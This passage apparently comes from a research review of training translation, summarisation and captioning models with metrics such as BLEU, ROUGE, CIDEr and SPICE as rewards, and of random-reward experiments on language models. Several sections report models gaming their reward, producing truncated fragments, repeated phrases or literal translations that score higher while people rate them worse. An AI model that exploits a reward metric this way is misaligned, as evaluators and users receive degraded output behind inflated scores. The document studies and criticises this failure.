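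| CIDEr | Preferably many reference captions per image, and word counts for the whole collection | Very low | Distinctive words that many people use for the image | Correct details that no reference mentions; the importance of a word, as opposed to its rarity |
| Learned metric | Existing human ratings for its training; often a reference text for each input | One run of a neural network | Similar meaning in different words, fluency | Texts unlike its training data; errors that its raters missed |
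| Direct human judgement | A labeller for every output | Seconds to minutes of work | Anything that the labeller notices | Facts that the labeller cannot check; differences between labellers |
| User behaviour | A working service with users | Little beyond running the service | Whether people act as though the output helped them | The reason for an action; outputs that no user saw |
| Reward model | Labellers for the training data, but no reference texts | One run of a neural network | Features of a text that predict people's judgements | Unfamiliar kinds of text; labellers' shared mistakes; minority preferences |

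## Benchmark experiments with BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr as rewards

From 2015 onwards, many experiments used the same basic design. Researchers took a model trained on reference texts, trained it further with a metric as the reward, and scored it with a metric on new inputs. The scores usually rose, but the reward was not the only change that could have raised them. The second stage also trained the model for longer, trained it on its own text, and tended to make its most likely words even more likely.

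### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues tested their method, MIXER, on three tasks. One model, trained on about 179,000 examples, wrote headlines of about ten words from the first sentences of news articles. Another translated TED talk subtitles from German to English, with 153,000 sentence pairs. The third described photographs from MSCOCO, which has five human-written captions per image. The reward was ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other two tasks.

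The gradual switch from supervised loss to REINFORCE, described earlier, began after 20 passes through the data (25 for translation). After every five additional passes, training applied REINFORCE to two more words (three for translation). Headlines were limited to 15 words, so about eight of these stages covered a whole headline.

Starting reinforcement learning at the end of the sentence keeps the search small. If a well-trained model has about 50 plausible words at each step, there are 2,500 ways to write the last two words and about 10²⁵ ways to write the last fifteen. The opening of the sentence also comes from the reference, so an early mistake cannot ruin the rest of the sample.

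The table gives test scores with greedy decoding. The middle column is for the method, described earlier, that feeds a model some of its own words but keeps the reference as the target, and so uses no reward.

| Task and metric | Supervised training | Own words as input, no reward | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
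| Captions, BLEU | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, the method without a reward achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain, so much of the improvement there may come from training on the model's own words. The evidence for the reward is stronger in headline writing, where training on the model's own words without a reward lowered the score, while MIXER raised it by more than three points.

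Ranzato and colleagues also trained a second headline model, with BLEU as its reward, and scored both headline models on both metrics. The BLEU-trained model scored 9.32 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the supervised model and 5.80 for the ROUGE-trained model. It also beat the supervised model on ROUGE-2, by 15.1 to 13.01. Training on ROUGE raised ROUGE-2 but lowered BLEU, a drop that reporting only ROUGE would have hidden. The likely reason is that this version of ROUGE-2 measured only recall, so padding a headline could raise its ROUGE-2 score while lowering its BLEU score.

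### Self-critical training for captions

The largest gains were in image captioning. Rennie and colleagues trained on 113,287 MSCOCO images and tested on 5,000 others. They used CIDEr-D as the reward and the score of the model's own greedy caption as the baseline. Captioning researchers usually multiply CIDEr by 100, so scores can exceed 100. Their simplest model scored 90.9 after supervised training and 106.3 after self-critical training. Beam search narrowed the gap, raising the supervised model to 94.0 and leaving the self-critical model at 106.3.

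The CIDEr reward mattered more than the self-critical baseline. MIXER, trained on CIDEr with its own learned baseline, reached 104.9 on the same test. Rennie and colleagues also found that MIXER's gradual schedule was unnecessary for captions, because applying REINFORCE to the whole caption from the start was faster and gave equal or better results.

On the public MSCOCO leaderboard, their system raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. That comparison mixes the effect of the reward with differences between the systems, because the entry combined four models with a newer design. The effect of the reward is clearer on the 5,000 test images, where a similar group of four models scored 106.5 after supervised training and 115.2 after training on CIDEr, both with beam search.

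Rennie and colleagues then trained the simplest model on each of four metrics in turn. One of these, METEOR, is an overlap metric that also accepts matching word stems and synonyms. The table shows how many points each reward added to or subtracted from the supervised model's scores.

| Reward | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
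| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most when it was used as the reward. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three metrics considerably, which is why captioning researchers adopted it. Training on METEOR lowered all the others.

In early runs with CIDEr-D as the reward, much of the gain came from captions that broke off in fragments such as "with a" or "and a", despite the metric's safeguards against gaming. Rennie and colleagues fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word. A caption that stops after "with a" then contains "a" followed by the marker, a sequence that hardly ever appears in a reference.

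Training also made the models assign much higher probabilities to the words they chose. For a photograph of a gull, a group of four models gave "a white bird flying over a body of water" as its top caption both before and after self-critical training, but the average probability per word rose from about 63% to 98%. A shift of this kind can change which words the models choose in other cases, and it became central to the later dispute over translation.

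Later work continued to use self-critical sequence training. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy caption's score with a different baseline and got better results without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still uses a CIDEr reward after supervised training, with the average score of several captions for the same image as the baseline.

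### Smaller gains in strong translation models

Ranzato and colleagues worked with small recurrent networks. In 2018, Wu and colleagues tested BLEU rewards on Transformers, the architecture that large language models still use, with up to 24 million sentence pairs. Compared with supervised training alone, their best mixture of supervised loss and reward raised BLEU from 24.29 to 25.04 for Chinese-to-English translation, from 34.12 to 34.63 for English to Chinese, and from 27.02 to 27.48 for English to German. The mixture's scores are averages over at least five runs.

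Before the supervised loss was added, the model scored 24.70 on Chinese-to-English translation when it generated its training translations by random sampling, and 24.42 when it used beam search. Beam search finds better translations, but they are so similar that the model learns little from comparing them.

Extra text improved translation more than the reward did. When Wu and colleagues had the model translate four million additional Chinese sentences and added the results to its supervised training data, it scored 25.31 without reinforcement learning. Adding English text as well raised the score to 26.13, and a BLEU reward then raised it to 26.73. The reward still helped with the extra data, but much less than it did in captioning.

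### The constant-reward experiment

Gains this small could come entirely from a change unrelated to the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* by giving every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality.

A constant reward can change a model's output probabilities. In the three-output example used earlier, every reward would equal the average, so the average gradient on each logit would be zero. But training uses individual samples, and without a baseline each sampled output becomes more probable. The model samples A six times in ten, and a single step then raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.74, making A even more likely to be sampled next. Over many steps, probability tends to collect on words that the model already preferred. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness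 effect.

They examined it in isolation by simulating the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. In one version, the reward was 2 for the correct word, 1 for the ten words most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. The correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely changed even after a million steps. REINFORCE can strengthen only the words that the model samples, and while a low-ranked word goes unsampled, the model keeps receiving rewards for the mediocre words ranked above it.

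This would matter less if correct words were usually near the top. The real translation model ranked the correct word first about two thirds of the time, and fourth or lower in about half of the remaining cases.

Choshen and colleagues then trained the full model, which translated German into English. Its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a BLEU-based reward and to 30.72 with the constant reward. Several other rewards gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84. The model's next-word probabilities also became peakier. Their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training with the BLEU reward. The researchers concluded that at least part of the usual improvement might be unrelated to the reward.

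They also proved that minimum risk training, because of the bias noted earlier, can miss the highest expected reward. Their proof uses a model with three outputs and one adjustable parameter θ:

p(a) = θ, p(b) = 2θ², p(c) = 1 − θ − 2θ²

The rewards are 1 for a, 0 for b and 0.5 for c, so the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25. Minimum risk training with two samples settles at about θ = 0.295 instead. The proof is correct, but in this example the expected reward is only slightly below the maximum, at 0.5605 compared with 0.5625. Other models could lose more. In the word-choice simulation, minimum risk training behaved much like REINFORCE, but with a weaker peakiness effect.

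### The reply

Two years later, Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the comparison under two conditions. In the first, they took a German–English model trained on TED talks and continued training it on the same talks with reinforcement learning. In the second, the model had been trained on WMT 2015, a large general collection, and had to adapt to TED talks. They ran each version three times and reported average BLEU scores; those shown here use a beam of five.

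| Training after the supervised stage | Familiar talks | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training with BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the new references | – | 29.38 |

The best version with one sample per input also made sampling slightly less random, and it reached 24.86 in the new domain. With the settings that worked for BLEU, the constant reward made the model worse there, so its reported score is that of the starting model. A learning rate ten times smaller avoided the damage but gained only about 0.1 points. Self-training, in which the model learned from its own translations of the talks, did no better, so seeing the new German sentences was not enough.

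The constant reward failed because it made the model much peakier without moving probability towards correct words. In the new domain, it raised the average probability of the model's favourite word by 52 percentage points and lowered that of the correct word by 12. The BLEU reward also made the model much peakier, raising the favourite word's probability by 40 points, but it raised the correct word's probability by 9.5 points.

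Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied peakiness directly by changing how randomly the model sampled. On familiar talks, more random sampling roughly halved the rise in the probability of the ten most likely words, yet the BLEU score hardly changed. More random sampling also moved more correct words out of the lowest ranks, which the earlier simulations had suggested would be nearly impossible. Those simulations treated each word choice separately. In a real model, all contexts share parameters, so training on one sentence can make a rare but correct word more likely in another.

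### Reconciling the two studies

The results differ mainly because the models had different amounts left to learn. Choshen and colleagues continued training on the data their model had already learned from and gained 0.42 points. On familiar talks, Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained at most about half a point with any reward. When a real reward can add so little, small side effects of training can hide its contribution. In the new domain, the same kind of reward added between two and seven points, and a constant reward did not match that gain.

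Negative updates also mattered. Without a baseline, translations that score 0.30 and 0.40 receive almost the same upward update, much as they would under a constant reward. Subtracting an average of 0.35 changes the multipliers on these updates to −0.05 and +0.05. In the new domain, subtracting the average added almost two points to the plain BLEU reward's gain, and minimum risk training, which compares five translations at once, added about four and a half.

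One disagreement remains between the two studies. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a constant baseline stopped their model from learning, and took this as further evidence that the reward did not cause the gains. Their model also gained 0.41 points from a constant reward, while Kiegeland and Kreutzer's gained 0.01 on familiar text. The two teams used different data, model sizes and learning rates, and Choshen and colleagues estimated a separate reward for each word by sampling possible endings to the sentence. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

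The larger gains matter less in practice because BLEU requires reference translations, and supervised training on the same references reached 29.38 (last row of the table), higher than training with any of the rewards. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU to simulate the ratings a person might give when no reference exists. Their results are good evidence that a translation model can learn from scores, but a developer who already has references for the new domain should first use them for supervised training.

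The earlier cross-metric tests also bear on the dispute, although their designers did not intend them as controls. Rennie and colleagues' four reward-trained models all started from the same supervised model and trained on their own captions. Training on BLEU raised the BLEU score by 4.6 points, while training on METEOR lowered it by 3.3. The content of the reward clearly affected what these models learned, so peakiness and extra training do not explain everything. The tests do not measure how much of the 15-point CIDEr gain a constant reward would have produced.

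### Random rewards in large language models

The same problem appeared again on a larger scale in 2025. By then, developers were training language models on mathematics, usually with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer check with a coin toss. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with correct rewards added 29.1 percentage points, random rewards added 21.4, and rewards for matching a known wrong answer added 24.1.

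Random rewards usually did not help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes harmed them. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the difference.

Before training with random rewards, 65% of Qwen's solutions already contained Python code, although it could not run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. During training, the share of solutions with code rose to about 96%. An instruction to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points with no training at all. Shao and colleagues attributed the increase in code during training to GRPO's clipping rule. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 is not pushed any higher once it reaches 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit never applies. Random updates can therefore strengthen common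 behaviour more easily than rare behaviour. When the researchers switched clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

A second explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement.

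Part of the apparent gain also came from a low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format, the markup that surrounds a user's question, substantially lowered its accuracy before training. Much of the later improvement consisted of adapting to that format, which returned the model to roughly the score it would have had without the markup. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note on the same experiments, reports that irrelevant text in the prompt raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the model it started from when that model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no further training.

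Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested random rewards on saved versions of OLMo 2 using newly generated arithmetic problems, and sometimes found large gains. They trained two versions on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version was saved at the end of general pre-training and the other soon after training moved to a more selective mixture of text. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to as much as 80.0%, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each version could already do.

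The 80.0% is the best of 16 runs, though, and the average gain was only 4.5 points, so a researcher who tried one random seed could have reported a large gain or none. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes similar conflicts between earlier studies, one of which found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares three explanations (clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model) and leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

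### Controls for metric rewards

These findings, which concern mathematics, show that an improvement over the starting model is weak evidence that a reward is useful. An experiment also needs a run with the same data, number of steps and settings, but an uninformative reward. The findings don't show that gains from BLEU or CIDEr are illusory.

The best uninformative reward to use as a control depends on the algorithm. A constant reward works for REINFORCE without a baseline, but is useless under GRPO because equal rewards produce no update. Random rewards are the usual alternative. Shuffling the real scores among the outputs for each input would match a metric such as BLEU more closely, because the scores would keep their range and spread but no longer indicate which output was better.

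Both runs need several random seeds, and the starting model should use its best available prompt and decoding method. Beam search alone reduced the CIDEr gain of Rennie and colleagues' simplest model from 15.4 points to 12.3. Tests of large language models also need material newer than the models' training data, and the experiment should include more than one model family. These precautions also apply to newer work that trains large models with BLEU as the reward, such as the 2025 project BLEUBERI.

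Better-controlled experiments can show that a reward raised the score, but not that readers would prefer the text. For one article, the reference headline was "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action", but MIXER's began "greece does not take radical measures", which states as fact what the prime minister had warned might happen. A system can gain three ROUGE points on average and still make many such errors. Testing on a second metric helps only a little, because BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr all reward shared wording and so fail to penalise many of the same errors. Rennie and colleagues examined captions and judged the new ones more accurate, but did not report ratings from independent readers. Google's translation team and the summarisation researchers Paulus and colleagues did collect human ratings, and higher metric scores did not reliably lead to higher ratings.

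## Human ratings of models trained on automatic metrics

Three research teams asked people to rate a model's outputs before and after training on a metric. Ratings of Google's translations did not change, raters found news summaries much harder to read after the model was trained on ROUGE, and ratings of image captions improved. Studies comparing metrics with human ratings of ordinary text help explain these results.

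### Google's translation system

The 2016 paper that introduced GLEU, by Wu and colleagues, describes the neural system that Google built for its translation service. Supervised training of the English–French model took about six days on 96 graphics processors. Reinforcement learning with GLEU as the reward then took about three more. For each source sentence, the average score of 15 sampled translations served as the baseline, and training maximised

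(expected GLEU reward) + 0.017 × (log-probability of the reference translation)

The supervised part had more influence than its small weight suggests, because the log-probability of a 25-token sentence was around −36 after supervised training, while GLEU scores lie between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning raised the English–French BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. The English–German score barely changed, going from 24.67 to 24.60. Combining the predictions of all eight models raised the English–French score further, to 40.35 without reinforcement learning and 41.16 with it.

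Some of the gain from reinforcement learning came from fixing a problem that the decoder could also fix. Beam search tends to produce translations that are too short, so Google's version includes a correction for length and a penalty for leaving source words untranslated. On development data, reinforcement learning added 1.7 BLEU points without them and only 0.8 with them. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning had already trained the model to cover the whole sentence.

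Raters fluent in English and French saw four French translations of each of 500 English sentences side by side and scored each translation from 0 to 6. A 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, a 4 meant that the translation kept most of the meaning, perhaps with grammar mistakes, and a 2 meant that it left out significant parts.

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
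| Neural system, supervised training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons why the ratings did not rise: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people see as quality. We can roughly check the first two using the table. The supervised neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based one and its rating was 0.59 higher, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14 to the rating. The paper gives no margins of error, but if the per-sentence difference between the two neural systems' ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 500 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.045. A rise of 0.14 would then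 have been visible, though a much smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

Because of this result, Google's team doubted that reinforcement learning improved anything except BLEU, so it left the method out of its later tests on production data.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

The damage was much easier to see in summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with reference summaries of about 53 tokens. After supervised training, they trained one version further with only reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward and the self-critical baseline from captioning. They trained another on a mix of the two losses, with a weight of 0.9984 on the reward loss and 0.0016 on the supervised loss.

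Raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then judged summaries of 100 test articles without knowing which model had written each summary. Five people scored each one from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and for relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
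| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores was by far the least readable. It also came last on relevance, which is closer to what ROUGE is supposed to measure, though raters may have given some summaries lower relevance scores because they were so badly written.

One test article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had missed his 100th race for McLaren. The reinforcement-only model's summary opened with two complete sentences and then broke into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." A few stray full stops and the words "In" and "And" followed. The summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's. According to Paulus and colleagues, the most common readability problem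 in the reinforcement-only model's output was short, truncated sentences towards the end of summaries.

The earlier police example shows how ROUGE-L can reward broken sentences. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the output "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75. Without its verb, "police the gunman" scores 0.86, because every remaining word matches. A model can therefore score higher by leaving out a word that may not match. ROUGE-L also doesn't check whether a sentence is finished, so a fragment that matches a few reference words can raise the score. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, nearly all summaries ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence.

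Adding the supervised loss repaired readability because it made the reference summaries, which consist of whole sentences, more probable. A full stop after "Lewis Hamilton has" therefore became less probable, regardless of its effect on ROUGE-L. The supervised loss had a weight of only 0.0016, but a weak, steady pull towards grammatical text can probably determine grammar where the reward has little influence on it. Adding this loss also reduced the gain in ROUGE. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the mixed model kept 1.57 of the 2.86 ROUGE-1 points that pure reinforcement learning had added. On *New York Times* articles, a mixed model kept 2.77 of 2.96 points, but Paulus and colleagues did not report human ratings for it.

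The evidence that mixed training beats supervised training is weaker than the evidence that training on ROUGE alone does harm. The two differ by only about 0.3 on a ten-point scale, measured on 100 articles with no significance test and no control run using an uninformative reward. Raters also did not score factual accuracy separately. The mixed model's summary of the racing article was readable enough, but it included the claim that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is false and makes little sense.

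### Captions trained on SPICE and SPIDEr

By 2016, image captioning researchers had reason to distrust their standard metrics. BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE gave captions written by people lower scores than those of the systems that won the 2015 MSCOCO challenge, even though people were still much better at describing pictures. A new metric, SPICE, was meant to solve this by comparing meaning instead of wording. It parses each caption into a scene graph, a list of the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, "A red fire truck on a city street" gives a truck, a street, the fact that the truck is red, and the fact that it is on the street. The score depends on how well the generated caption's graph matches the graph of the reference captions. In its designers' tests, SPICE agreed strongly with human ratings and, unlike the older metrics, ranked human captions above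 those of the MSCOCO systems.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, tried SPICE as a reward. To judge each word, they sampled several completions of the caption from that point and averaged their scores, which gives more precise credit than one reward for the whole caption. The optimisation worked, but the captions were so poor that the team left the SPICE-only model out of its formal rating study. For a photograph of a fire truck, the model described a red double-decker bus and continued "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". SPICE ignores almost all grammatical errors as long as its parser can read the caption, and a repeated phrase adds little to the scene graph that could lower the score.

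Liu and colleagues concluded that a captioning metric must give high scores to all captions that people consider good, and only to those. SPICE gives good captions high scores, but it also gives high scores to captions that people don't consider good. The team therefore proposed SPIDEr, which adds SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight. The CIDEr part reduces the reward for repetitive or ungrammatical text, because such text contains many n-grams that never occur in the references.

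"Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr" compared three versions of the same model: one with supervised training only, one trained further on SPIDEr, and one trained further on a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. Three experienced raters judged each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority rating was used. After supervised training alone, 38% of captions were rated at least okay. Further training with either reward raised this share significantly, and SPIDEr beat the weighted sum by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014). All three models were still far below the 87% that human-written captions reached in a separate check.

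The model trained on the four older metrics nevertheless beat the SPIDEr model on all four, scoring 101.3 against 100.0 on CIDEr. A developer choosing by leaderboard score would have picked the model people liked less. Both models started from the same supervised training and differed only in the reward, so the 4-point difference in human ratings is good evidence that the choice of reward affects how people judge the output. The comparison with supervised training alone is weaker evidence because the experiment didn't control for the extra training.

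Sample captions suggest what the raters noticed. For a picture of people playing a video game, the model trained on older metrics wrote "a group of people standing in a room", while the SPIDEr model mentioned the game. The vague caption leaves out the most important thing in the picture, but it is safe under an overlap metric because many references contain the same common words.

One possible reason that captions gained in human ratings and Google's translations did not is that the captions had more room to improve. Most of the supervised model's captions were bad, while the translations were already rated close to the human translator's. Each image also has at least five reference captions, which makes it harder to score well by copying one writer's phrasing, and a caption of about ten words gives a model fewer chances to make errors than a news summary does. No study has separated the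 effects of these factors.

### Agreement on single texts and on whole systems

SPICE had passed the usual test for a metric, which compares its scores for existing outputs with human ratings. The WMT translation conference runs the largest regular test of this kind. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) covers 16 language pairs, 14 of them with reference translations, and around 20 translation systems per pair.

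In those 14 pairs, BLEU scored 0.770 for comparing whole systems and 0.543 for comparing different translations of the same text. The system score measures how closely the confidence that one system is better than another, as calculated from the metric, matches the confidence calculated from human ratings. The text score measures how often the metric puts two translations in the right order, with ties included. The organisers also tested deliberately limited metrics for comparison. One that saw only the translation, without the source or a reference, scored 0.572 on systems and 0.494 on single texts. BLEU beat it by about 0.20 on systems but only about 0.05 on single texts.

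Single texts are difficult for learned metrics too. *In the Blind*, a 2026 paper on choosing between candidate translations, tested three such metrics on WMT25 outputs from 37 systems and found that they picked the translation people preferred only 56–58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Agreement was weaker still when the test included only the best-rated translation of each paragraph, with correlations with human scores of 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. This matters for training because a strong policy often produces several good translations of the same sentence, and the reward has to reflect the differences in quality between them.

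A metric can be nearly useless on one sentence but reliable on a test set because averaging reduces its error. Suppose system A's translations are truly 0.2 points better than system B's, and the metric's error in comparing two translations has a standard deviation of 1 point. On one sentence, the metric scores A higher about 58% of the time. Over 500 sentences, the standard error of the average is only 0.045 points, and the metric scores A higher practically every time.

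Averaging cannot remove a consistent bias. If the metric gives every translation by B a bonus of 0.3 for its style, A's measured advantage becomes −0.1. A then scores higher in 46% of single-sentence comparisons but in only about 1% of comparisons over 500 sentences, so more data makes the metric wrong more often.

Recent evaluations suggest that BLEU's accuracy depends heavily on the material. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared nine systems in pairs. Document-level BLEU and chrF, a similar metric that counts runs of characters, each put between 30 and 34 of the 36 pairs in the same order as human raters, depending on the test condition. Learned metrics agreed with the raters less well. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) evaluated translations by eight models of passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic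 Chinese novel full of cultural allusions. BLEU's ranking of the models had almost no relation to the human ranking (a Kendall correlation below 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement). BLEU's accuracy can even vary between two directions of one language pair. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), it was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto and moderately accurate from Esperanto into Spanish, while the learned metrics COMET and MetricX did better in both directions.

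The quality of the references accounts for some of this variation. At WMT25, human raters placed the reference translation below several machine systems for English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. BLEU's system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.151 lower for these pairs than for pairs where raters ranked the reference first. A weak reference is an even bigger problem for training than for evaluation, because if the policy already translates better than the reference, a BLEU reward pulls it towards a worse translation.

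Lavie and colleagues also calculated that a difference of 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU itself. It takes 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human ratings will show a significant difference and agree on which system is better. Google's gain of 0.81 is below both thresholds, as are the gains of 0.46 to 0.75 that BLEU rewards gave the 2018 Transformer models. The thresholds come from longer texts and newer systems, so they apply only roughly to these experiments. Still, they show that a difference of one to three BLEU points can be statistically significant even if readers wouldn't reliably notice it.

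### BLEU and literal translation

BLEU's best-documented systematic error is that it gives too high a score to translations that follow the source word by word. This happens largely because the human translators who write the references tend to keep the order and structure of the original sentence and to choose simpler, more standard phrases than people use when they write freely. Linguists call the result translationese.

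Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, built a model that rewrites stiff German in a translation system's output as natural German. They took millions of sentences from German newspapers, had a machine translate them into English and back, and trained the model to recover the original German from the result.

The 2016 test set had two halves. In one half, the sources were English news articles and the references were professional German translations, so the references were translationese. In the other, the references were original German news articles and the sources were their English translations. The table shows how the rewriting affected each half. Fluency is rated on a five-point scale, and accuracy is the share of translations in which raters found no factual contradictions.

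| References | BLEU | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | 38.2 → 32.2 | 4.49 → 4.59 | 94.4% → 95.0% |
| Originally German | 29.9 → 35.7 | 4.65 → 4.77 | 95.6% → 98.4% |

People rated the rewritten text slightly higher in both halves, although BLEU fell by 6.0 points in one and rose by 5.8 in the other. When the team applied the same model to a stronger translation system, BLEU on the English half again fell by almost six points, while fluency stayed about the same and accuracy rose slightly. The gains in human ratings are small, but raters saw no deterioration, even though a six-point drop in BLEU would normally be taken as a sign of much worse output.

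In a follow-up experiment, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when developers build a system around such a metric. It started from the design of the system that had won the English–German competition at WMT 2019 and tuned two versions. One was tuned for the highest BLEU against standard references, and the other for the highest BLEU against references that linguists had reworded as much as possible, which removes much of the translationese. Tuning consisted of deciding which components to keep and setting the weights used to choose among 50 candidate translations for each sentence. It did not use reinforcement learning, and it resembled best-of-N more than policy-gradient training.

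The version tuned to standard BLEU scored higher on standard BLEU, 45.0 to 39.8, but human judges rated it lower. Professional linguists scored 1,000 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6 and gave it an average of 4.27, against 4.72 for the other version. On fluency alone, they preferred the version tuned to standard BLEU in 27.2% of comparisons and the other version in 63.8%.

The translations show why. For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the BLEU-tuned system wrote "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest", which in German says literally that tomorrow is a different animal. The system tuned to paraphrases wrote "Morgen ist alles anders" (everything will be different tomorrow). For "You have to tip your cap", the BLEU-tuned system told the reader to tilt their cap over, while the other used the German idiom about taking off one's hat. Literal translation was sometimes better. In a sentence about support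 for a political run, the system tuned to paraphrases translated "run" with a German word for a rush or an onslaught.

Freitag and colleagues also looked at which n-grams gave the BLEU-tuned system its advantage. The most important were stock phrases such as "Er sagte, dass" (he said that), which appear whenever a translation keeps the structure of the English sentence. With paraphrased references, the most important n-grams had more content, such as the German for "people lost their lives".

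Both versions were tuned with the same BLEU formula, so the difference in quality came from the references. Better references would remove part of the problem, but linguists would have to rewrite them by hand for the millions of sentences in a large system's training data. With ordinary references, a BLEU reward pushes the policy towards literal translation at every update. This may have offset real improvements in Google's system, although Wu and colleagues did not test for it.

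### From measuring to optimising

In ordinary outputs, overlap with a reference and quality tend to rise together because both depend on the same skill. A weak translation system chooses wrong words and also writes clumsy sentences, so the number of wrong words is a fair guide to how well the sentences are written. Training on the metric directly increases the number of words that match the reference, but the sentences may not improve. The model can learn to produce poor text that scores well, such as strings of matching fragments or captions that name the same bus four times. Such texts were rare among the outputs that researchers had used to validate the metric, so a high correlation with human ratings on those outputs is no evidence that the metric would score these texts sensibly.

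A metric can therefore rank the outputs of models that were not trained on it fairly well and still fail as a training target. In Liu and colleagues' terms, a correlation study mostly tests whether good texts get high scores. It does not fully test whether all high-scoring texts are good, because that depends partly on texts that no system has written yet. Optimising a model for the metric is an efficient way of finding bad texts that score highly.

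Some of the translation systems competing in WMT25 had used learned metrics during their development, for example as part of a reward. Lavie and colleagues recalculated each metric's agreement with people using only systems that were unlikely to have done so, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, a widely used version of COMET, but barely changed for BLEU, from 0.770 to 0.769.

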